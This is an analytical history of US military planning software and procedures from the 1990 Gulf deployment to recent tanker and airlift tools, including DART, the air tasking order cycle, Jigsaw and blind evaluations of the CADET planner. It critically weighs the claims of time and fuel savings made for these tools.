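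C-day was August 7, and the first brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division began to move the next day. For the first four days, generals planned in secret, mostly by telephone, and made many of the main decisions before anyone could enter the data. Central Command then worked from a short priority list that its staff could retype several times a day. On August 10, Forces Command, which selects Army units in the United States, ordered scores of support units to deploy. It sent at least nine sets of corrections and additions over the next two weeks.

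Some commanders consulted old plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into the Desert* (2026) reports that the officers who wrote these plans had long since retired, and that commanders treated the plans only as a starting point. Between August 11 and 13, the requirements of the first seven units to deploy rose by 60 percent. The commander's initial request was already six or seven times the Air Force's airlift capacity. In this case, people who had lost touch with a plan's authors discounted its figures rather than following them blindly, and units asked to take more.

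The software was the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which ran on the WWMCCS computers. In August 1990 it was still two older programs with incompatible files behind a shared menu, although its supporters had promoted it for years as a single system for planning and carrying out a deployment. The procedure required units to confirm their passengers and cargo five days before a flight, but few could, because they were receiving people and equipment up to the last moment. The airlift command solved this by telephoning each unit about two days before its flight to ask whether it would be ready. An official message could take six hours or more to arrive.

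Some changes were impossible to enter directly. If a unit landed at a different airfield from the one in the plan, an operator could record this only by altering the original requirement, so the database then showed the actual airfield as the planned one. One team could also erase another's work. During the later move from Europe, US European Command's staff entered dates and locations in one copy of the database while the Army's staff in Europe entered units and cargo in another. When the Army staff loaded its copy, it erased everything European Command had entered.

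Stucker and Kameny attributed much of the early confusion to training. In exercises, planners had started with a complete and stable list, so they had become good at executing a plan that never changed. JOPES could estimate the transport for a force from typical figures, before anyone had chosen the actual units. Most organizations waited for exact cargo lists instead, so they could not give even a rough total. In a note dated September 13, 1990, later declassified and published on the Pentagon website GulfLINK (1996), transport planners took the rougher approach and advised entering personnel in blocks of 1,000 passengers.

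Central Command had its first really useful database by the end of August, after 15 to 20 days of work. Even then, simple questions were hard to answer. Everyone wanted to know how big a division was and when the last of it would arrive, but that information was spread across many lines of the database that planners kept changing.

The deployment nevertheless succeeded. In six months, the Army selected nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies to go to Saudi Arabia. The sealift fleet grew to over 200 ships, according to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm*. Stucker and Kameny, who criticize JOPES at length, still judge that the deployment would have taken substantially longer without a common database. They also note that Iraq did little to interfere. The improvised list was good enough because the Americans had weeks to repair it.

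That autumn, Transportation Command was asked whether two heavy divisions, a cavalry regiment and their support could get from Germany to Saudi Arabia by January 15, 1991. It said they could, given certain amounts of airlift and sealift. Its calculation assumed that the move would start at once, but President Bush did not announce the deployment until November 8, several weeks later. People still called the move feasible even though that assumption no longer held, and many of the cargoes arrived several weeks after January 15.

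### DART and the time it saved

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) came out of a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its developers had meant it as a testbed for new ideas, but in the fall of 1990 they rushed its development to meet Transportation Command's needs during Desert Shield. Transportation Command and European Command used it that winter.

DART copied a deployment database from WWMCCS onto a workstation, where a planner could select all lines that met a condition, such as units due at one port before C+10, and change them together. Ready-made searches found common errors, such as dates out of order, more passengers than a unit was authorized to have, and air bookings for cargo that could not be flown. The planner then set the number of ships and aircraft, ran a simulation, and viewed the late arrivals on graphs.

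With the older systems, planners often waited days after running a simulation before they could change the plan in response. Berliner and colleagues, who helped build DART, wrote that DART and a similar program called JFAST had cut this delay to minutes. They gave no timed comparison, but they did set a requirement that DART allow three courses of action to be analyzed in two hours. They thought the planner's skill with the new tools had become the main limit on analysis.

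They expected planners to spend the time considering more alternatives. Stucker and Kameny found more modest uses during the war. Planners used DART to track how many ships the second wave of deployments would need, look for missing or inconsistent data, and back up parts of the database daily. They corrected errors in DART and then separately in JOPES, because they feared overwriting good data. So DART made it much quicker to try out a change, but changes to the shared plan still went through JOPES. Nobody seems to have measured whether planners examined more options or understood their plans any better.

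### Did DART repay 30 years of research?

DART is best known for the claim that it alone more than repaid DARPA's 30-year investment in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* attributes this claim to DARPA. A broader version extends it to all US government spending on AI research over 30 years, and cites an August 1994 Commerce Department assessment of the American AI industry.

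People who repeat the claim do not show the calculation, so it is unclear whether the savings were in ships, flights, planners' hours or an estimated value for arriving sooner. For the claim to be true, the savings would have to be very large, because DARPA's Strategic Computing program alone spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, though not all of it on AI.

The dates are evidence against savings on that scale during the war. DART's first user manual is dated November 16, 1990, after the first wave of deployments had ended. DART did help with the second wave, but cargo from Germany arrived weeks late in that wave. Stucker and Kameny's study is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of DART in the war, and it reports no savings in dollars. Later use might have saved more, and a generous estimate could include the programs that followed DART. But no published evaluation appears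 to support the claim, so it is best treated as a sponsor's boast.

AI's share of the benefit is also doubtful. Russell and Norvig credit AI planning techniques with generating in hours a plan that would have taken weeks. Yet Berliner and colleagues wrote in December 1992 that DART's developers had not yet added the part that would build a deployment database from a list of major forces. Much of the speed came from modern workstations, a relational database and a graphical screen, all of which businesses already had. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), by BBN, one of the companies that developed DART, lists DART as the research program's first demonstration and SOCAP, which did generate plans, as the second.

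### Breaking up the list for Iraq, 2002–03

The Pentagon retired the WWMCCS computers in the 1990s. Route Fifty's *Defense makes critical system switch to GCCS* (1996) describes a test that summer in which officials moved the existing operation plans onto the replacement, the Global Command and Control System. The Pentagon also kept the practice of building one long list for each war.

In late November 2002, General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, asked for some 300,000 troops for a possible invasion of Iraq. The request was nicknamed the "mother of all deployment orders". Under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the Pentagon split the prepared list into separate requests for forces and approved them in stages over the following months. Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), which draws on interviews with Rumsfeld, gives his reasons. UN inspectors had just gone back to Iraq, and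 ordering the whole force to move would have suggested that President Bush had already decided on war. Smaller orders kept up the pressure while leaving room for diplomacy. Rumsfeld also thought the deployment system was a relic of the Cold War that offered little between peace and full mobilization.

On this reading, the database constrained planning too tightly, and Rumsfeld, as a civilian leader, was right to override it. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in 1961 that the nuclear plan was designed to be carried out as a whole, and Rumsfeld refused to accept the same answer about a conventional plan. The invasion began on March 20, 2003, with a much smaller force than the one that fought in 1991, and American troops were in central Baghdad by April 9.

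Many officers disagreed. In an April 2003 article in *The New Yorker*, Seymour Hersh quoted current and former planners who said that Rumsfeld had thrown out the one document that kept a deployment in order. A combat brigade's request could be approved while the request for the truck company or port crew it depended on still awaited a signature. *On Point* (2004), the Army's history of the invasion, says that the piecemeal process disrupted the flow of support units. In December 2003 the General Accounting Office told Congress that the force had lacked trucks and supply troops, and that supplies had piled up on the way to the units that needed them.

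These shortages were real, but it is harder to show that splitting the list caused them. Rumsfeld also wanted a smaller force, which would have meant fewer trucks under any procedure. In 1990, Central Command itself had sent combat units first, with only enough support to receive them, but it then had months to send more support before the fighting started. No deployment list could have prevented the delay to the 4th Infantry Division's equipment, which spent weeks on ships in the Mediterranean because Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops through.

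Both sides were partly right about the system's rigidity. Rumsfeld needed options smaller than the whole list, and the system did not offer them. But splitting up the list also broke dependencies between its lines that were hard to see. An official reviewing a single request might think a port crew was unnecessary, even though another unit could not land without it. Ten years earlier, Stucker and Kameny had proposed preparing packages of combat and support units in advance, each with its equipment lists and loading plans, so that planners could tailor a deployment without taking it apart line by line.

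## The daily air plan, from 1991 to the 2020s

Once aircraft reach a war zone, a daily document called the air tasking order assigns them to missions. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led staff in Riyadh wrote one order for each day of flying, starting about 40 hours before that day's first takeoff. The main record of how this process went is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which civilian and military analysts compiled.

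### From target list to takeoff

The staff set up this cycle in the fall of 1990:

| Riyadh time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 1200 | Planners meet, then a board discusses targets and how to share out the flights |
| 1530 | The air commander approves the share of effort for each type of mission |
| 2000 | The Army's proposed targets are due |
| 2000–2400 | Intelligence officers check each target and work out which weapons, and how many, would destroy it |
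| 2400–1000 | A night team matches aircraft to targets |
| Day 2, 1100 | Deadline for changes |
| 1200–1500 | The staff publishes the order |
| Day 3, 0400 | Flying begins and lasts 24 hours |

On this schedule the staff took 24 to 27 hours to write and publish an order. Units then had 13 to 16 hours to receive it and plan their flights. Officers called this a 72-hour cycle because it spanned three days, though some counted only the time before flying began and called it a 36- or 48-hour cycle.

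Each entry in the order listed a mission's number, call sign, aircraft, weapons, target and time over the target. Special instructions covered radio frequencies, safe routes, rescue, refueling and rules of engagement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* described the wartime order as "a 600-page computer printout". Even a training order from November 1990 went out as a message in 37 sections.

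Clerks typed the order into the Computer Assisted Force Management System, which sent it to terminals at air bases, but aircraft carriers had no terminals. In 1989 the Air Force and Navy had sent an order for 1,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) to a command ship by satellite, but neither service followed this up. In 1990 the Navy tried paper tape, a military message network, a relay through the Pentagon, and the WWMCCS computers, but all were too slow or unreliable. The fastest method was to fly the order to the carriers in an S-3, a Navy patrol plane.

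### Twenty-three thousand changes

Planners had five months to prepare the orders for the first two days of bombing, and they changed almost nothing in those two orders after publishing them. But the parts of the plan depended on each other so closely that when planners made a few changes in December, they needed a week to work out the effects on the rest. They were surprised that the first day passed without four or five midair collisions with tankers.

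Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, thought the script was too precise and refused to let planners finish the third day's order in advance. He wanted them to learn "how to do chaos war". On the second evening, the new order was due at 1800, but by 2200 the staff had produced only 30 to 40 percent of it. Major General John Corder, Horner's operations deputy, sent it out incomplete.

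Over 43 days the staff planned 116,818 sorties and logged changes to 22,942, about a fifth of the total. Daily changes peaked at 981 on the 42nd day. The fifth day had 975, about 400 of them because of weather. New targets and new times, which disrupted units the most, made up about 40 percent of all changes. The true total was higher because some changes that planners made by telephone were not logged.

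A high number of changes does not prove that the planning was bad, since changing an order is better than bombing a target that another crew has just destroyed. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, the chief planner, did not consider changes a problem and often telephoned new targets straight to the wings. But F-15E crews wanted at least six hours' notice, and F-117 crews reported that changing more than four lines became dangerous because they had to rush their checks for enemy defenses and other aircraft.

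The U.S. Air Force's survey traced two groups of aircraft through the order for January 21. Planners went through at least five versions of their master attack plan, the list from which other officers built the order. Their worksheets sent 24 F-16s to the Baghdad area and eight F-111s to Tallil. The two attacks were about 200 miles and 11 hours apart, but they were assigned the same escorts. Someone then moved both groups to airfields in western Iraq, but only the F-111s' new target reached the published order. The F-16s eventually bombed a suspected chemical plant and a different airfield. Four F-111s turned back for lack of a tanker and two because of equipment faults, so only two dropped their bombs. Although the planners could change an order in minutes, they had lost track of what their aircraft were doing, and their own records credited the attack on the F-111s' airfield to forty F-16s.

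Other services found ways around the order. Royal Moore, who commanded Marine aviation, says in an interview in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Anthology and Annotated Bibliography* that the Marines entered their flights in generic form and settled the details themselves. The Navy at first listed the exact flights it planned, but soon copied the Marines. Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, the naval commander, concluded in a March 1991 report, which the U.S. Department of Defense later put online, that the order had become "increasingly unresponsive to rapidly moving events". Arthur preferred "kill boxes", map areas where crews could choose targets on the spot.

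### Software or coordination?

Slow software and poor communications lengthened the cycle. Colonel James Crigger, the air staff's director of operations, wrote in September 1990 that limited communications largely determined how early units had to submit targets. The staff had prepared for at most 2,400 sorties a day, but by the tenth day Glosson was asking for more than 3,000, which brought the software close to its limit. For the first three weeks, the order came out between 1800 and 2100, several hours later than Glosson wanted.

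Still, on the fall schedule, the final typing and publishing took only two to five hours. The staff spent eight hours collecting proposals, four checking targets and ten matching aircraft to them. Faster programs could have shortened some of this work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Tools for Mission Planners* (1989) reported that computers had already cut the time needed to plan a complicated F-16 strike from a day to minutes. But that was one squadron planning its own flight, whereas the Riyadh staff had to coordinate tankers, escorts and several services.

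Some of the planning cycle was set aside for people to disagree. On January 31, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the overall commander, told Horner to propose a division of sorties among the ground commanders 72 hours before each order took effect. These commanders then had a day to ask for changes before a final recommendation at 48 hours. Faster software would not have removed that day. Glosson's telephone calls bypassed the cycle, but also the people who might have noticed that a strike had no escort. Both causes mattered, and coordination probably set the lower limit on the cycle's length.

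### Better software, the same process

The Air Force's next planning software was CTAPS. The Federation of American Scientists described the Theater Battle Management Core Systems (TBMCS) as its replacement. *Theater Battle Management Core System Systems Engineering Case Study* (Collens and Krause, 2005) explains that TBMCS let staffs from national headquarters down to individual wings plan and control air operations and coordinate them with land and sea forces. That dealt with one of the problems of 1991, when software from different theaters was incompatible and the carriers had none.

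Collens writes in *Theater Battle Management Core System* that the program had no formal requirements and was under strong pressure to deliver quickly. It failed its first operational tests, which delayed it further. According to AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, it reached the field in about 2000, after five years of development. By February 2005 the Pentagon's test office, in *Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS)*, had judged it effective.

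TBMCS changed how staffs filled in and shared the order, but apparently not who had to agree on it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how long the planning cycle took before and after TBMCS, but air staffs continued to describe it as taking 72 hours. The center in Riyadh had close to 2,000 people in 1991, and around 2019 a DARPA manager still described a typical center as having up to "a couple of thousand". Staff in Qatar planned the refueling schedule, one of the hardest parts of the plan, on a whiteboard until 2017.

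### The whiteboard in Qatar

Refueling had also been a problem in 1991. Planners assigned each tanker to particular strikes, and the schedule broke down on the third day. They recovered by sending tankers to fixed areas of the sky, where strike aircraft could find them, and by keeping some tankers in reserve for emergencies.

The planners at Al Udeid air base in Qatar had to decide which aircraft would refuel from which tanker, where and when. They did it with magnets and markers on a large whiteboard, and a late change could upset the whole arrangement. In an invented example, each tanker can give away 100,000 pounds of fuel, and four groups of aircraft ask for fuel in this order:

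| Group | Fuel needed (pounds) | Assigned in order of request | Better assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | Tanker 1 | Tanker 1 |
| B | 40,000 | Tanker 1 | Tanker 2 |
| C | 60,000 | Tanker 2 | Tanker 1 |
| D | 50,000 | Tanker 3 | Tanker 2 |

The better assignment uses one fewer tanker. If group D then needs 65,000 pounds, total demand rises to 205,000 and two tankers are no longer enough. Twenty groups can be assigned to eight tankers in more than a billion billion ways, even before considering times and distances.

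In spring 2017 the planners switched to Jigsaw, a program the Air Force had developed with the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies. Jigsaw put the whiteboard on a touchscreen and flagged scheduling errors. At first people still chose the matches, and the program mainly did the calculations for their plan and checked it. The Air Force added automatic planning later.

The reports agree that Jigsaw saved a lot of work but differ on how much. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Cyber Airmen fuel innovation*, the job went from five people working 8 to 12 hours a day to three working four or five hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a drop from five or six people working at least eight hours to one or two working two or three hours. By these figures, person-hours fell by about 60 to 95 percent.

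The fuel figures vary even more. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, quoted Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, the air commander in the region, as putting the saving at 350,000 pounds a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 400,000 to 500,000 pounds, which is two or three full loads for a KC-135 tanker and worth $750,000 to $1 million. Federal News Network later reported about 200,000 gallons a week, or some 1.3 million pounds. Fewer or shorter flights also save maintenance and parts, but the Air Force found those savings hard to price.

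By 2021 Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit behind Jigsaw, was claiming total fuel savings of more than $500 million. Four years at $1 million a week would come to about $200 million, so the claim could be right only if weekly savings later rose sharply or Kessel Run counted savings more broadly. NATO bought Jigsaw that year. ExecutiveGov (2021) quoted a NATO officer's estimate that it made planning 800 percent faster and also halved the time required, but those two figures contradict each other.

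Even the lowest of these figures is better evidence of plan quality than most planning programs have. Other people had already decided which aircraft would fly and how much fuel they needed, so two schedules for the same day had the same aim and differed mainly in cost. The staff did the job every day, could use the whiteboard as a baseline, and could check the result against fuel records within a day or so. A careful evaluation would also have adjusted for the number of sorties, because flying fewer sorties saves fuel whatever program the planners use.

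Fuel use is a poor measure of some other qualities, though. Spare tankers rescued the schedule in 1991, but by this measure a reserve tanker that refuels no aircraft looks like waste. Fuel savings also don't show whether the strikes were worth flying, because a perfect refueling schedule would get the same score for a pointless raid as for a decisive one.

### Airlift and dispersed planning

A newer airlift program makes the trade-off between economy and reserves explicit. ARTIV, which the company DEFCON AI delivered to Air Mobility Command in 2024, works out which aircraft, crews, routes and bases to use to move a unit. It uses mathematical optimization and contains no language model. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* reports that users can set it to favor low cost, speed or resilience. A separate part simulates how an enemy might disrupt the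 move and recommends backups, such as spare aircraft.

Retired General Paul Selva, a co-founder of DEFCON AI, said that a run of ARTIV takes five to ten minutes, while planners who do the calculations properly need days, or at best hours. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers only the calculation, not the time needed for everyone involved to agree. When ARTIV was delivered, it could not send its plans to the operations center that directs individual aircraft.

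DARPA's RSPACE program addressed the danger that an attack on a single planning center, or on its communications, could stop planning for a whole theater. AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force* describes software that let several sites share the work, so that one could plan strikes while another planned tankers. A second tool compared flights in progress with the plan and warned of knock-on effects. The Riyadh staff had lacked such a tool on January 21.

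Craig Lawrence, who managed RSPACE, said planners never came to like a tool that produced a plan at the press of an "easy button", so his team let them direct each step. The Air Force would still have had to rewrite its guidance on who was responsible for what. As the program neared its end around 2019, Kessel Run was evaluating only the monitoring tool.

No measured results from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public for either ARTIV or RSPACE. The Air Force's DASH trials, covered in a later section, produced timings, but for software that suggests options to people directing a battle already under way.

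## Tests of software that filled in a commander's plan, 1996–2003

Most of the air planning programs helped people fill in and share a schedule. In 1996 the Carnegie Group, a software company in Pittsburgh, began building CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which automatically wrote most of the schedule for a ground battle. The Army paid for it through a small-business program. CADET's builders asked officers to grade its plans alongside those of human staffs without telling them which were which. An Army laboratory also had eight officers plan with it at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas.

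### From a sketch to hundreds of tasks

CADET started from a course of action (COA) that people had already chosen. A planner entered the COA's sketch and statement through a separate drawing program, which turned them into a list of 5 to 50 units, 2 to 20 main tasks for the two sides, a few rules about their timing, and map corridors and boundaries.

CADET then broke the tasks down using its knowledge base, a library of task types with rules for each. Kott and colleagues give the example of artillery that scatters mines from a distance. The rule checks whether the guns are within range of the site and adds a move if they are not. If the unit is short of fuel or mines, the rule also adds a resupply. A formula calculates the firing time by dividing the number of rounds by the number of guns and their rate of fire. To use invented figures, six guns that each fire two rounds a minute would take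 six minutes to fire 72 rounds.

The program built the plan in steps. In each step it added 10 to 20 tasks, about 5 percent of a finished plan, and found units, times and routes for them before adding more. These decisions depend on each other. A safer route takes longer, and a unit that arrives ten minutes later may find the enemy already there and need a different task. Much larger and much smaller steps both produced worse plans.

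CADET gave each task a window of possible start times and narrowed it as other tasks were added. Suppose that at Arden, 1st Battalion can start its assault on the bridge at any time from 0800 to 0900, and 3rd Battalion must start securing the far bank between 30 minutes and two hours after the assault starts. 3rd Battalion's window is then 0830 to 1100. If it cannot arrive before 1000, the window shrinks to 1000 to 1100. CADET scheduled the most constrained and most important tasks first, and gave each one to the first suitable unit with free time. It chose routes with a standard shortest-path method, favoring either speed or cover.

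For losses, CADET adapted a formula by the military analyst Trevor Dupuy:

attacker's losses = K × attacker's posture × (defender's strength × terrain × defender's posture ÷ attacker's strength)^0.41

K is a constant, and "posture" is a factor for what a side is doing, such as defending from prepared positions. Doubling the defender's strength raises the attacker's losses by about a third. Ground, Kott and Budd (2002) report in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* that Dupuy's original version gave results users did not expect, so the builders changed the equations and coefficients to match the judgment of panels of officers.

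The whole expansion took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Users then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing the result and changing either the matrix or the original sketch until they were satisfied.

### How CADET represented the enemy

A planner could enter the enemy's likely moves, and CADET added more. CADET followed the action, reaction and counteraction sequence used in course-of-action (COA) analysis.

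When a brigade passes through another brigade's lines on its way to attack, both are exposed to artillery for a while. CADET's rule for this maneuver checks for enemy guns within range and, if there are any, adds a bombardment that starts 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. A separate rule for the bombardment adds tasks to find the enemy guns and to fire back at them, and assigns units to each.

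The software ended each chain of moves at a depth of three. Experienced officers advised this limit, and the builders found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, because each step depends on all the earlier predictions being right. If each prediction has a 60 percent chance of being right, the enemy's reaction occurs as planned 60 percent of the time, the counteraction fits 36 percent of the time, and the next step fits 22 percent.

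The rule can fail against a clever enemy because CADET chose a reaction without comparing it with the alternatives. Kott and colleagues concede that the chosen reaction may be so vulnerable to the counteraction that an intelligent enemy would probably not use it, which would make a large part of the plan wrong. In the example, the enemy might keep its guns silent until the brigade has passed, and the scouts and guns assigned to the counteraction would have no bombardment to respond to.

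They argue in defense that the experts behind the rules had already considered likely counteractions. That should work well enough against an enemy who fights as those experts expect. But Ground and colleagues mention that US forces have sometimes fired artillery as bait, to draw return fire and destroy the guns it came from. An enemy who tried this against a CADET plan would strike at the fourth step, just after the chain ended.

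### Infeasible plans, left visible

Many planning programs search for a workable plan, going back to change an earlier choice when they reach a dead end. CADET almost never went back. If a task did not fit, it finished the plan anyway, highlighted the conflict and left the user to fix it.

The builders had good reasons for this. Most conflicts were about timing, and users often knew solutions that were not in the knowledge base. Sometimes a commander would rather accept the risk than change the plan. Other conflicts showed that the course of action itself needed to change, which was outside CADET's role. Users also made better repairs when they could see the whole plan.

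Some of the conflicts CADET flagged came from its own scheduling choices. Suppose two tasks need artillery at 0900. Either battery can do the first task, but only Battery A is in range for the second. If CADET gives Battery A to the first task, it has to flag the second, although using Battery B for the first would solve the problem. A planner who sees the warning may alter a sound COA. Scheduling the most constrained tasks first makes such mistakes less common but cannot prevent them all.

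The checks caught errors that staffs make when planning by hand. Ground and colleagues list the common ones as leaving units idle, giving units more work than they can do, and counting on support that is out of range. Officers who wanted a drone over a target at all times also tended to forget the time needed to refuel and service it. In a hypothetical case, a drone spends one hour flying out, two over the target, one flying back and two on the ground. Continuous coverage takes three drones, but a planner who forgets the ground time will ask for two. A program should make fewer of these arithmetic and bookkeeping errors than a tired staff.

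### The blind grading

CADET's builders compared it with human staffs on five brigade attacks from recent Army exercises. They found the sketches and handwritten synchronization matrices the staffs had produced, then ran CADET on the same courses of action without adjusting its knowledge base. A retired Army officer then edited CADET's results, changing or deleting 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

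The builders typed up the handwritten matrices and made two versions of every plan, one in its original style and one altered, for a total of 20 packages. In the altered staff plans, they tidied the spelling and abbreviations so that the plans looked machine-made. In the altered CADET plans, they added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms.

Nine officers, most on active duty, each graded four packages from four different scenarios. They gave one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, a second for completeness, and a verbal comparison with the Army's usual work. A grade of 5 meant typical quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2. CADET's plans scored higher than the staffs' in two scenarios, lower in two, and tied in one.

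Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality". The data are too thin for that. Nine judges with four packages each made 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. The 95 percent interval for the difference, CADET minus staff, is roughly:

−0.2 ± 1.96 × 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = −0.2 ± 1.3

So CADET's plans could have been from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better than the staffs'. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the gradings were independent, when each judge supplied four of them. The test makes it unlikely that CADET's plans were far worse than the staffs'. That was useful to know in 2002, but it does not show that the plans were equally good. Narrowing the margin to half a point either way would have taken about 120 gradings each of CADET's plans and the staffs'.

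Both averages were also below 5, so the judges thought both sets of plans slightly worse than the Army's usual work.

The disguises produced a larger difference than the one between CADET and the staffs. Kott and colleagues give the averages for the two undisguised sets and the range across all four, from which the other two follow approximately:

| | Staff plans | CADET plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade look | 3.9 | about 4.0 |
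| Machine-made look | about 5.0 | 4.4 |

Tidying the staffs' plans raised their average by about 1.1 points with no change in content. Among the neat plans, the staffs led CADET by about 0.6. Kott and colleagues point out that CADET beat the staffs by 4.4 to 3.9 when neither was disguised, but that comparison is between CADET's neat plans and the staffs' messy ones. With only nine or so gradings in each cell, all of these gaps could be chance. Still, a future test should give every plan the same format, because neatness may affect the grades.

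In a few cases the original COA statement was missing, and the builders reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's finished matrix. CADET's input may therefore have included some of the staff's own solution, which would have helped it in the comparison. However, some judges strongly disliked the length of CADET's matrices. They apparently assumed that officers had wasted time writing down so much detail, and gave lower grades as a result.

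The judges never complained that CADET had neglected the enemy. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) write that the plans seemed to anticipate enemy moves well ahead, but they call this "largely an illusion". CADET worked backward from the key events in the human sketch, so preparations for those events appeared early in the matrix. It did not look ahead and could not reason about deception. Experienced officers who had only the finished matrix could not distinguish these early preparations from real anticipation of the enemy.

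### Forty times faster, by one way of counting

A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, which covered less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review by one person. A staff plan took about 16 person-hours, or about 40 times as much. Kott and colleagues overstate this difference as "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of nearly 100.

Nobody timed the staffs. People who had taken part in or observed similar exercises estimated that four or five officers worked for three or four hours, or 12 to 20 person-hours in total. The figure for CADET excludes the time spent entering the sketch and statement, on the grounds that a future headquarters would receive them in digital form. If entry took one person an hour, CADET's total would be 1.4 person-hours and the ratio of staff time to CADET time would be about 11.

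Elapsed time matters more than person-hours to a commander waiting for a plan. It fell from three or four hours to 22 minutes, again excluding data entry, which is still a large saving at a factor of 8 to 11. The review may also have been too short, since 20 minutes would allow only four seconds per entry if a plan had 300 entries.

### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

The grading covered only finished plans. In fiscal 2000 the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tested how a staff would work with CADET, according to *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002). The laboratory joined CADET to a sketching program, a tool for writing the COA statement, and software that merged the sketch and the statement. It called the combination the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES).

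Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, spent three days on the trial. On the first day they had four hours of training, much of it on how to move files between the programs and avoid crashes. Observers then split them into two groups of four with roughly equal skills. On the second day one group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used ICCES. On the third day they swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each time, a group had to deliver three COA sketches with statements, and one matrix for the COA it thought best. (Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, one for each method, apparently by mistake.)

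The groups that used ICCES edited only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. After editing, the plans compared well with the handmade ones, and estimated losses and mission times were about the same for both.

The similar loss estimates are weak evidence, since the builders had already tuned CADET's formula to officers' expectations. They show that the tuning worked, but not that either estimate would match losses in a real battle. The editing rate is more informative. The officers at Fort Leavenworth changed about five times as large a share of the entries as the retired officer did before the blind grading. They may have cared more about a COA they had devised, or they may have found errors that the retired officer missed. Some entries may also have gone unchanged because nobody checked them.

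Observers also recorded how long each group took, but Rasch and colleagues published no times. They wrote that the trial confirmed a potential to shorten COA analysis by several hours, but warned that entering the sketch might take as long as drawing it by hand. The savings came later, when CADET produced the detailed plan. The warning makes it more important that the 0.4 figure leaves out data-entry time.

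### Did creativity suffer?

Some officers had worried that such tools would make planning mechanical and plans predictable. Rasch and colleagues wrote that the trial had "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command, and Kott and colleagues repeated the claim.

The trial could hardly have found such harm, because it did not cover inventing COAs and the officers supplied every COA themselves. Rasch and colleagues likewise say the plans were no less imaginative because the officers could draw whatever they liked. Programs that invent COAs also existed by then, and the next section covers them.

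That freedom was limited, because the statement tool accepted what Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2003) call "constrained natural language" in *Incorporating AI into military decision making*, and CADET could break down only the kinds of task in its knowledge base. Users could add new kinds without programming, but not every kind they might need. Over months, a staff might gradually come to favor COAs that the software handled well, which two days of planning could not have revealed.

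The trial also did not test the opposite hope, that a fast tool would lead staffs to try more unusual options. Each group had to produce three COAs however quickly it worked, and a detailed matrix for only one. The groups produced four sets of three COAs, two by hand and two with ICCES, so the laboratory could have measured how much the COAs in each set differed. Rasch and colleagues reported only that they saw no evidence of less imaginative plans.

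The judges in the blind grading did not rate how predictable the plans were. A better test would have given officers several CADET plans to study and then asked them to play the enemy against a new one.

Rasch and colleagues were more careful in the body of their paper. They wrote that they had too few runs for statistically valid results, could not fully control for personalities, and had introduced new problems by swapping the groups. By the third day the officers were used to working together, and those who had planned by hand first had to remember training from two days before. Given these caveats, they should have written "did not observe" instead of "dispelled".

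### Trouble reading the matrix

Officers had difficulty understanding the matrices that CADET produced, although they had used the format for years. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a synchronization matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is much less useful for conveying someone else's. Officers who build a matrix by hand have just argued over every cell. In the Arden matrix, "shells enemy's road 0530–0830" reminds them that the tanks must not reach the bridge before 1st Battalion does at 0800, but a newcomer sees only a unit and two times.

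CADET's matrices were also unusually large, and users got lost in them. Hiding the minor tasks would help if size caused the officers' difficulty. But if they struggled because they hadn't written the matrix themselves, they would have just as much trouble with a short one from another human staff. Neither experiment separated these explanations, although giving the officers a matrix that a stranger had written by hand would have been an easy first step.

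The builders had tried to make CADET easy to follow. They chose a simple scheduling method partly because users understood its results better, and they rejected an existing planner partly because it might not show users how it arrived at counteractions. Users could also click on a cell to see which unit was involved and where it was. CADET was still hard to follow, and Rasch and colleagues recommended showing the plan as an animation. That would make movements easier to follow but would not explain the reasons behind the plan, such as why the guns stop at 0830.

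The officers also wanted ICCES to update the sketch and statement automatically when they changed the matrix, but it could not. After editing a tenth of the matrix, they had to update the other two by hand or leave them out of date.

This difficulty casts doubt on both experiments. If officers cannot easily follow a matrix they did not make, leaving 85 to 90 percent of it unchanged is poor evidence that they agreed with it. The judges in the blind grading were also reading other people's matrices, and their comments on the same plan often differed sharply. Their grades may have varied widely partly because the plans were hard to read.

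### The end of step-by-step review

Users could follow CADET's reasoning by expanding the plan about ten tasks at a time, reviewing and correcting each addition before going on. Kott and colleagues report that users typically did this only a few times. Once they knew the program and trusted its conclusions, they had it produce the whole plan at once.

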